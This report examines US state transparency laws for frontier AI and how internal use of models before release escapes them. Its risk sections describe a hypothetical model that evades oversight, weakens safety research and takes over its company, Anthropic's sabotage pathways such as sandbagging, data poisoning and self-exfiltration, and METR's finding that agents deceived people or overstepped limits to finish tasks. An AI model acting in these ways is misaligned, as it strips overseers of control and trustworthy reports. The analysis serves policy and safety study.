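# Internal use of AI models and disclosure duties triggered by release

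## Transparency reports at release and the use of models before it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build, such as the models behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Lawmakers worry that such models could help someone make a weapon, or that the models could carry out cyberattacks on their own or escape their developers' control. Since 2025, a few laws have required developers to tell the authorities or the public how they handle those dangers. In the United States, the main public document about a particular model is the transparency report, which the developer must publish when it releases the model.

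Companies put their models to work well before that. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to its 3,000 employees and offers it to no one else until June. For five months the model writes much of the company's software and helps to train the next model. Nobody outside can use it, so the company may owe the public no report until June. If it then decides to keep the model to itself, it may never owe one. (A company with large enough revenue would still have to send a state agency a confidential summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from the internal use.)

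### The laws and the companies they cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and later signed amendments that rewrote it to follow California's law more closely (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027 (DLA Piper, 2026), so California's is the only one of the three in force in December 2026. Illinois does not require large developers to publish a safety framework or submit to outside audits until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

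The duties in the European Union's AI Act for providers of general-purpose models took effect earlier, on 2 August 2025, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which compares the European and American rules.

The three state laws define the companies they cover in nearly the same words. California's version, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so further training can push a model over the threshold. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, long before that model is ready for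 release.

The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and has no high-revenue affiliate could therefore train a frontier model and use it in-house every day without falling into this class.

### What a transparency report contains

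In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It wanted standardised reports that would give the government and the public timely and accurate information. Under the law, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it "deploys" a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means, roughly, making it available to a third party.

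For most frontier developers the required contents are modest:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on them

In their transparency reports, large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their frontier AI framework, the published account of how they manage such risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical,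 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A developer can include all this in its system card, the long technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model. The developer may redact trade secrets and security-related details, provided it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the full text for five years.

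The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this list almost verbatim. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to supply their summaries in a machine-readable format. Illinois's clause on transparency reports has no later start date, so it seems to apply from January 2027. However, the summaries concern assessments under a framework that the state does not require until 2028. This mismatch should matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

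An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to put safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability in place before they began training a model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *California's SB 53*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, describes the 2025 law as a pared-down successor that focuses on deployment. Some parts of SB 53 do cover internal use, chiefly the framework and the confidential summaries, but developers don't have to publish a report on an individual model until they release it.

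### From training to general release

A developer first trains a model on vast amounts of data, then refines it on practice tasks and examples of good behaviour. During training, only staff can see the model, and outsiders may not know it exists. Testing overlaps with the later part of training. Staff measure what the model can do and how it behaves, and they sometimes give outside evaluators access. The evaluation group METR, for instance, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks before its public release in 2025. The public has to wait for whatever the evaluators or the developer later publish.

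Internal use can begin while testing is still going on. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, defines internal use as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper use almost the same definition and distinguish internal use from development, saying that a model is in internal use once it is doing real work and producing value for the company. This distinction is hard to apply in an AI laboratory, where the real work often consists of developing the next model.

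Some models then go to a few selected outside organisations, a stage known as early partner access. These partners learn what the model can do, but everyone else still depends on the developer's announcements. General release opens the model to customers, academic researchers, journalists and competitors. Kwon and Casper stress how much information this produces without the developer's help, since users complain, researchers run their own tests and rivals look for weaknesses. A model used only internally produces none of this information, and a regulator cannot independently find out that it exists.

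Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It had no plans then for a general commercial release because it feared that wide access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, traced this early history from Anthropic's own documents. Outsiders know the February date only because Anthropic chose to put it in the system card.

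### What models do inside the company

The best figures on internal use are for writing software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far the company has automated its own work, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code as of April 2026, and engineers review that code before accepting it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) attributes the figure to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google's share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

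Some reported figures are higher than Anthropic's 80%, but most of them measure something looser. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said "90%-plus" on a podcast, TechSpot reported. In January 2026, leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI told Fortune that AI wrote all of their code (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*), but that describes particular people and not a whole company. The same confusion arose earlier, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the figure of 90% and added that it held "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the average across the company at more like 50% of merged code. The 80% figure is firmer for 2026 because Anthropic states what it counts.

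The share of code a model writes is a poor guide to how much of the research it does. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September 2026 the company gave a more relevant figure: Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share of code and the share of work Claude leads measure different things, but the gap between them fits the company's description of a workplace where people still choose most of the goals and Claude does much of the execution.

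Running experiments is part of that execution. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

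In another trial, which left more to the models, a team of Claude agents devised and ran all the experiments on an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

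Developers also use models to build and evaluate other models. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models help produce synthetic training data, reinforcement learning environments, and safety evaluations, and that developers use AI graders during training. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. A Claude judge also decides which coding sessions count as successes, so part of the company's evidence about how well Claude works relies on Claude's own judgments.

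This work requires access that customers' chatbots don't have. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal system may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems, and employees with the right permissions can rewrite its instructions. Some internal versions also have fewer safeguards. Companies keep helpful-only models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals interfere with research and testing. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial measuring how much the model could help people with virology protocols. Such versions exist alongside the standard one, so their existence doesn't show that most employees work with an unrestricted model. Little is known about how permissions and safeguards vary between companies. In 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public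 evidence on how closely developers scrutinised their internal systems.

### How long internal use lasts before release

No reliable average exists for the time between a model's first internal use and its release. Delaney and colleagues put the usual interval at weeks or months. In their best-documented recent case, Mythos Preview, the announcement came exactly six weeks after the first internal version, and only partners got access then. The often-quoted figure of about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 dates from 2022 and 2023. Delaney and colleagues think intervals have probably shortened since then, but acknowledge that the exact length is often unknown. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 are not a reliable measure of this interval, because OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for much longer.

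A model can change how a company works within six weeks. In March 2026, before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams about the model. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with it as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller but considers the overall claim plausible.

Competition could again lengthen the time between a model's internal use and its release. A company whose model speeds up AI research has a reason to delay releasing it, because release would give rivals the same advantage. In 2025, Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep a growing number of the most capable systems internal, possibly for as long as they were in use.

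## What can go wrong before a model is released

AI developers and outside evaluators have done much of their safety testing just before a model's release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, was an early objection to that timing. Car makers run crash tests and toy makers check for choking hazards before selling their products, because those products mainly endanger the people who buy them. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may act on goals that nobody intended. Testing the model only after months of internal use cannot prevent harm that happened during those months.

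METR still considered testing before release necessary because it can prevent harms such as customers using a model for cybercrime. But it wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before wide internal use. Anthropic now does some of this. Delaney and colleagues note that it put Mythos Preview through a 24-hour review before internal use began. With a later, somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, it started with limited use in places with better controls. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) welcomed this caution but pointed out that the early review is much shorter than the one before release and relies mostly on evidence from older versions of the model.

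In April 2025, three months after METR's argument, Stix and colleagues described two larger disasters that could begin inside an AI company, out of public view. People could lose control of an AI system that runs the company's research, or a few people could use such a system to gain unchecked power. Together, the two works describe five routes to harm: sabotage by a misaligned model, theft, misuse by insiders, research that moves too fast for outsiders to follow, and exclusive control by a small group.

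### A misaligned model sabotages AI research

A model is misaligned when its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. This can happen because developers reward the wrong behaviour by mistake, or because a model that behaved well in training behaves differently in new situations. Some researchers also expect a capable system with almost any ambitious goal to adopt the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, because these would help it achieve that goal. Researchers call it scheming when a model pursues misaligned goals covertly and strategically.

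Stix and colleagues imagine a company that gives an AI system the broad task of improving AI research. The system first cuts the cost of training to a third, and the impressed developers give it more computing power and freedom. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. It gets better results when it quietly works around these obstacles, so its training reinforces the habit. Over time it learns to avoid human oversight. It gains access to data centres, weakens safety research that might expose it and shapes the models that will replace it. By the time anyone notices, millions of copies may be running across the company and its partners, and the developers may be unable to regain control.

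This scenario is hypothetical, and many things would have to go wrong at once for it to happen. In 2025, the main evidence for its central step came from controlled experiments in which models schemed, though not very competently.

A less dramatic failure would require only that one misaligned model corrupt its successor. Models already help produce the training data and tests for their successors, so a misaligned model could plant flaws in that material. The next model would learn from it and then take over the same work, so Delaney and colleagues warn that the damage could compound and be hard to detect. The model could also be one that someone has compromised, rather than one that developed bad goals by itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes compromised models among those that could manipulate safety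 research or poison training data.

Anthropic takes these possibilities seriously enough to assess eight "pathways" to sabotage, which METR (2026) listed in a review of the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them concern the company's own research:

- holding back effort across safety research in general
- undermining particular safety projects
- leaving hidden weaknesses in code that a later misaligned model could use
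- poisoning the training data of later models

In the other four, a model copies itself out of the company and operates alone, keeps a hidden operation running inside the company, sabotages research at other AI developers, or distorts decisions in major governments.

For any of this to happen, a model needs the means, a motive and an opportunity. Delaney and colleagues expect that as capabilities grow, arguments that a model lacks the means will fail first. Access controls and monitoring can limit opportunity, but a company that wants its models to do research has to give them access to its code and computing power. Delaney and colleagues therefore think that in the long run, the case for safety will depend mostly on showing that models lack a motive. Motive is also hard to measure, because models sometimes pretend to be aligned.

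Anthropic's analysis covers deliberate harm but not honest mistakes. thezvi considers this too narrow and cites recent failures at OpenAI, where models broke out of test environments in July 2026. In thezvi's account, much of the harm was incidental, including some corruption of the training process. If that is right, a company could end up with a damaged successor model even if no model tried to damage it.

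### METR's assessment of four companies

The broadest outside evidence on this danger comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than one new model, so it did not have to wait for a release and can repeat the assessment at regular intervals.

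Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out while working on a problem). Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then chose which of their confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

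METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

In assessing whether the agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions, skills that a lasting rogue deployment would require. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and what the companies told it about their own use.

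The findings show that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that cheats to finish a job is a poor choice for safety research, but it is very different from the patient schemer that Stix and colleagues describe.

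On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied and it was not fully reliable.

The companies had considerable influence over what the public learned. A company could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the release of its confidential information, so readers cannot tell whether another company started and then dropped out. Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated that, apart from any exceptions noted in the report, the companies had withheld nothing important to those conclusions.

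Because METR needed good relations with the companies, it avoided comparing them, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the overall assessment. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although they had that right for some of METR's earlier evaluations. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

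The reassuring part of METR's conclusion is the most likely to be out of date, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. thezvi found several of those arguments weak and would have leaned towards "medium".

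### Someone steals the model

A model can be stolen before the company releases it or even uses it. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief would need to get past the company's security and have enough computing power to run the model. They could then train away its safeguards, use it for large-scale attacks or put it to work on their own AI research. Stix and colleagues name foreign governments, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves. An employee might help them, or a misaligned model might copy its own weights outside the company.

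METR argued in 2025 that the risk of someone stealing a model's weights is unusually hard to undo. A company can end the risks from a model's use by withdrawing it from customers or telling staff to stop using it. But a thief can take the weights for as long as they exist, even if the company never trains or runs the model again. METR therefore wanted companies to secure their current weights before developing anything more powerful.

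Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than one already on sale, and may be harder. But they worry that internal models could become much more capable than public ones, and so more valuable to steal. METR acknowledged that secrecy offers some protection, because thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of. A rule that made companies announce such models early would weaken that protection, unless it kept sensitive details confidential.

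### An insider misuses an unrestricted model

A company may keep a helpful-only model, or run an ordinary one without its usual filters, and someone with access may ask it for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. This adds to the danger only if that person intends harm, the model offers more help than public tools do, and the company fails to notice in time.

Many more people can have this kind of access than work for the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. AI companies pay contractors to chat with models and give feedback on the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were not running on its platforms for this work. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced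 some 133 million exchanges. (These were not necessarily helpful-only models, because the filters are separate from the training that teaches a model to refuse.)

Anthropic then used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the testing transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either good or bad purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other gaps exist.

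In another, smaller incident, a few contractors did break the rules by using models outside their assigned work. Anthropic confirmed this after an outside tip in April 2026. One of the models was Mythos Preview, which the contractors could access without its biology filters for about two weeks. The Next Web reports that they took no weights or customer data, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

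A great many people have had the opportunity for this kind of misuse, but Anthropic's search found no clear case of serious harm. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, without considering the contractor platforms, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on company reports. It has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

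This risk continues after a model is released, so Delaney and colleagues count a public model as in internal use when staff run it with fewer safeguards or wider access than customers get.

### AI speeds up research faster than outsiders can follow

If AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same job faster, progress could keep accelerating. To illustrate this, Stix and colleagues assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so that developers can reach the same performance with a third of the computing. If an internal system raised that yearly factor from 3 to 9, the company's algorithms would improve by a factor of 9^0.5 = 3 in six months, which is a normal year's progress.

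Tripling the yearly factor therefore only doubles the speed. The example holds the new rate constant, but in a real feedback loop each new system could raise it again. How far this would go depends on what else limits research. A faster researcher helps less, for example, if a shortage of chips is already delaying experiments.

Fast research is not harmful in itself and could bring large benefits, but it leaves people less time to deal with everything else that might go wrong. Stix and colleagues expect developers to replace each system as soon as a better one is ready, which would leave little time to check whether either is safe. Governments and the public would also have less time, and they might not know they needed to hurry, because they can't try out an internal model. If the gains came mostly from better software, there might not even be a new data centre for them to notice.

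Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web. The company treats a doubling of its research pace caused by AI as an early warning. The scenario that worries it most is a single year of progress equivalent to scaling up AI development between a thousand and ten billion times.

There is less evidence that AI can run the whole process. Anthropic's CoBench test measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. It excludes problems that Mythos Preview handles reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, an earlier model. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

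Even developers find it hard to measure how far their models can automate research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and noted that most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models. According to the review, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. By August, its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements, and Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones. Outsiders who see only a summary of these assessments will struggle to tell whether progress is accelerating.

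### A few people gain exclusive use of very capable systems

An AI system could do exactly what its operators want and still be dangerous if very few people control it. Stix and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. In the gradual one, a company's AI workforce lets it outcompete ordinary businesses in almost any market, and governments come to depend on its systems for advice and strategic operations. The company gradually gains political power without anyone planning it.

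An executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to a new AI system could use it to seize power. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. A small group with enough capable AI agents might need far fewer people. The group could also try to build hidden loyalties into the AI systems that a government or its armed forces use.

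Both versions require systems much stronger than anything available to governments or competitors, and a lead that lasts long enough to exploit. The deliberate version also requires that nobody else in the company can see or stop what the group is doing. There is little direct evidence for any of these conditions. The existing evidence is about an earlier step, whether companies will keep their best systems to themselves.

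In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and 20% expected public release. Participants also saw pressures against secrecy, such as the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about new capabilities. One expected companies to keep their strongest model internal and sell cheaper models trained from it. In that case, a report published at release would describe the weaker model, and the public might never learn much about the stronger one.

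Anthropic staff use Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing data, but the company has no plans to release it, Axios reports. This is weak evidence that power is becoming more concentrated. Anthropic describes Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and never intends to release, and the model is only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's general index of capability. thezvi equates that lead to roughly a month of progress, though he suspects the real gap is larger.

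By 28 May 2026, less than two months after giving Mythos Preview to selected partners, Anthropic was planning to offer models with comparable cybersecurity skills to all customers within weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Competition and the need for income have so far kept such periods of exclusive access short, but they might not if a developer gained more from using a model for research than from selling access to it.

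### Does serious harm need public access?

One reply to these worries is that a model can do little harm until many people can use it. If so, lawmakers are right to tie the main public report to release. There is plenty of evidence that public access matters. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) described misuse of the company's services by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors and propaganda institutions. The cases included surveillance systems for tracking dissidents and a network of fake dating apps built to defraud people. Few of these users could have obtained a model that the company kept internal.

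The reply is largely right about misuse. Release gives far more people the chance to do harm, including many whom no employer has vetted. Insiders are fewer, but they may have a stronger model with fewer restrictions, and a single person could be enough for some of the worst outcomes. The added risk depends on how much more an insider can do with the internal model than with the tools already on sale, and Delaney and colleagues want companies to make this comparison. If a public model is almost as capable and has almost as few restrictions, internal access adds little risk.

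A stolen model may well do most of its damage once many people can use it, but the thief, not the company, decides when that happens. A report published at release would reveal too late that the weights had been poorly protected for months.

A model can carry out sabotage before it is released to customers. Some of the effects would reach the public only through a later release, for instance if a successor carried a hidden flaw into a product. Testing before release might catch the flaw, but this safeguard is weaker when companies use the same models to write the tests and grade the results. A rogue deployment could also do damage inside the company before there was any product to test. METR's findings suggest that in early 2026 a company could still have stopped a rogue deployment if it had noticed it.

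When a company uses AI to speed up its research, a lack of public access is part of the problem, because outsiders can't see how far the company has got. Wider access would inform them, but it would also let every other developer do research faster. Governments could get much of the same information from a confidential report, without the model itself spreading.

Exclusive control is the only danger that wide access directly reduces, because wide access would give rivals, governments and the public similar tools. But it would also give them to attackers. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for that reason, and Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Caution about public misuse can therefore lengthen the period in which only the developer and its chosen partners have the model.

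## How US laws define deployment, including access for partners

A developer that shares a new model with a few partners may have to publish a report long before general release. In the United States, this depends mostly on how the law defines "deploy". California, New York and Illinois define the word almost identically, and more broadly than ordinary usage does. Giving one outside customer access can count as deployment, but use by the developer's own employees does not, however long it continues.

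### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deployment in section 22757.11(e) of the state's Business and Professions Code. A developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model.

A developer "makes available" a model when it gives someone outside its organization access to it. The definition sets no minimum number of recipients, doesn't require anyone to pay and doesn't mention the public. Giving one company a free account would count, and so would letting it download the weights. The recipient probably doesn't need to have run the model, as long as it could. But the access has to come from the developer, so a theft of the weights wouldn't make a transparency report due.

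Selling a model's work also seems to fall outside the definition. If a developer's staff run an unreleased model on a client's code and send the client a list of bugs, the client gets the results but no access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in other people's software and reported some of them to the maintainers. Anthropic did this as a public service rather than for sale, and that work alone did not deploy the model.

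The act does not define "third party", but employees are easy to exclude because they act for the company. Another provision supports the view that internal use is not deployment. It requires a large developer's framework to cover its decision to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The reference to internal use would be unnecessary if such use already counted as deployment.

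It is harder to tell whether an affiliate counts as a third party. The act defines an affiliate, roughly, as a company under the same control as another, and it adds affiliates' revenue together to decide whether a developer is large. If the legislature had also wanted to count affiliates as part of the developer when they share a model, it could have said so in the same way. On the other hand, businesses usually use "third party" to mean someone outside the corporate group, and it would be odd to treat a group as one company when measuring its size but as separate companies when it moves a model between subsidiaries.

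Elsewhere, the act refers to outside evaluators as third parties, even though developers often invite or pay them. This suggests that someone can work for the developer and still be a third party, so a contracting firm could well be one. A freelancer who works under the company's daily supervision looks much more like an employee.

The listed purposes, from use to combination with other software, narrow the definition very little, because any one of them is enough and together they cover almost everything a customer might want to do with a model. But the list may exclude cloud hosting. Developers often keep their weights on rented servers, so a cloud company physically holds a copy. If the cloud company only stores and runs the model on the developer's behalf, the developer hasn't supplied it for the cloud company to use, so this is probably not deployment.

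### Access for development or evaluation

The exclusion is mainly what separates testing from deployment. It lets a developer bring in outsiders to look for a model's dangers before publishing a report on them. It also covers much of contractors' work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how workers on outside platforms compare answers, test safety and try to make models misbehave. These tasks are part of developing or evaluating the model, so giving the workers access should not trigger a report, even if they are third parties.

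Because the purpose only has to be "primary", some other use is allowed. For example, a test does not become a deployment if the evaluator also asks the model to tidy up a spreadsheet. The act does not specify how much other use would be too much.

It is also a little unclear whether the developer's purpose matters or the recipient's. The wording suggests the developer's purpose in giving access, and that reading is easier to apply. If the recipient's purpose counted, a contractor who broke the rules by using models outside their assigned work, as a few of Anthropic's did, could put the company in breach without its knowledge. How recipients use a model is still good evidence of the developer's purpose, especially if the developer knows about that use and lets it continue.

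The last words, "the frontier model", may be the most important, because the outsider must be developing or evaluating that particular model. The exclusion does not cover a drug company that uses the model to develop a medicine, or an AI company that uses it to develop a different model.

The exclusion has no time limit, no cap on participants and no requirement of secrecy, so a developer might be tempted to describe an early-access scheme as an evaluation programme. The label wouldn't determine whether the exclusion applies, because the scheme's primary purpose is a question of fact, but outsiders can hardly dispute that purpose if they don't know about the scheme.

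### When the report is due

Section 22757.12(c) requires the transparency report by the time of deployment, but law firms describe the trigger differently. Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as making the model available to a third party, while ZwillGen describes it as releasing the model. Mayer Brown's version is closer to the statute. A company that followed ZwillGen's might not publish the report until launch day, even if its first customer had been using the model for months.

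The report must give the model's "release date", which favours the looser summary because it suggests that the drafters had a single public launch in mind. But an express definition normally outweighs such a hint.

The report must be public even if the arrangement with the partner is secret. The developer can redact sensitive details but generally has to describe what it left out, so in most cases a company that deploys an unannounced model to one partner would have to reveal that the model exists. The same seems to apply if the partner is a federal agency that wants the model for its own work, because the act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk but not from its definition of deployment.

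A model can change a lot between its first use by a partner and its public launch. The developer must then report a second time only if it has "substantially modified" the model. Large developers write their own test for this, which they must explain in their frontier AI framework and follow. The act sets no minimum standard for the test. If large developers make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report on modified models, but they don't need a framework and so don't have to state a test.

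### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines deployment in the same words as California's law, including the exclusion. The deadline for the report is also the same, and large developers write their own test for substantial modification, as in California.

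The two laws differ more in which models they cover. The New York law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which is broader than Davis Wright Tremaine's description of it as applying to developers who make their models available there. The law therefore covers a model that only employees in a Manhattan office can use. Coverage alone does not trigger a transparency report, which still depends on deployment, but it matters for the duties that apply to internal use.

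New York's definition of a "person" may also help with the problem of affiliates, because it includes a group of persons acting in concert. A frontier developer is a person who trains a frontier model, so a parent and a subsidiary that build a model together could count as one developer, and neither would then be a third party to the other. Illinois's definition includes the same phrase, but California's list of definitions doesn't include "person". New York's new AI office can also make rules to implement the law, so it may settle some of these doubts without a court case.

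Illinois's governor signed the state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The text that the Illinois General Assembly sent to the governor adds "researching" to the exclusion, which also covers access for developing or evaluating the model. A university group could, for example, study how a model represents ideas without having to argue that this counts as evaluation. The added word doesn't help scientists who use the model to research something else.

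The change will probably make little practical difference, because a company that operates in all three states would still have to satisfy California's narrower exclusion. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized", which is a fair description of how they define deployment.

A large developer that misreads the definition could fail to publish a required report. In New York and Illinois, the civil penalty for that failure is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Neither state's penalty clause for missing reports mentions smaller developers.

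### Deployment in two federal bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. On 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AIREA). The bill would create a Department of Energy programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations for dangers such as a loss of human control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and deception of the people running the system.

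AIREA defines deploying a system as releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Letting a contractor use the system on the developer's own machines might not count as deployment, even if the contractor were a third party under California law. The wording is also unclear for systems that people use over the internet, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. The drafters surely meant to include such services, since the definition covers selling and otherwise providing access.

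Unlike the state laws, AIREA has no exclusion for evaluation, so sending a system to an outside laboratory for a week of safety tests would apparently count as deployment. This would matter less than it might seem, because deployment would not trigger a public report. AIREA would instead forbid deployment unless the developer was already meeting its duties to the programme, which are to take part and, on request, to hand over material such as the system's code, training data and weights.

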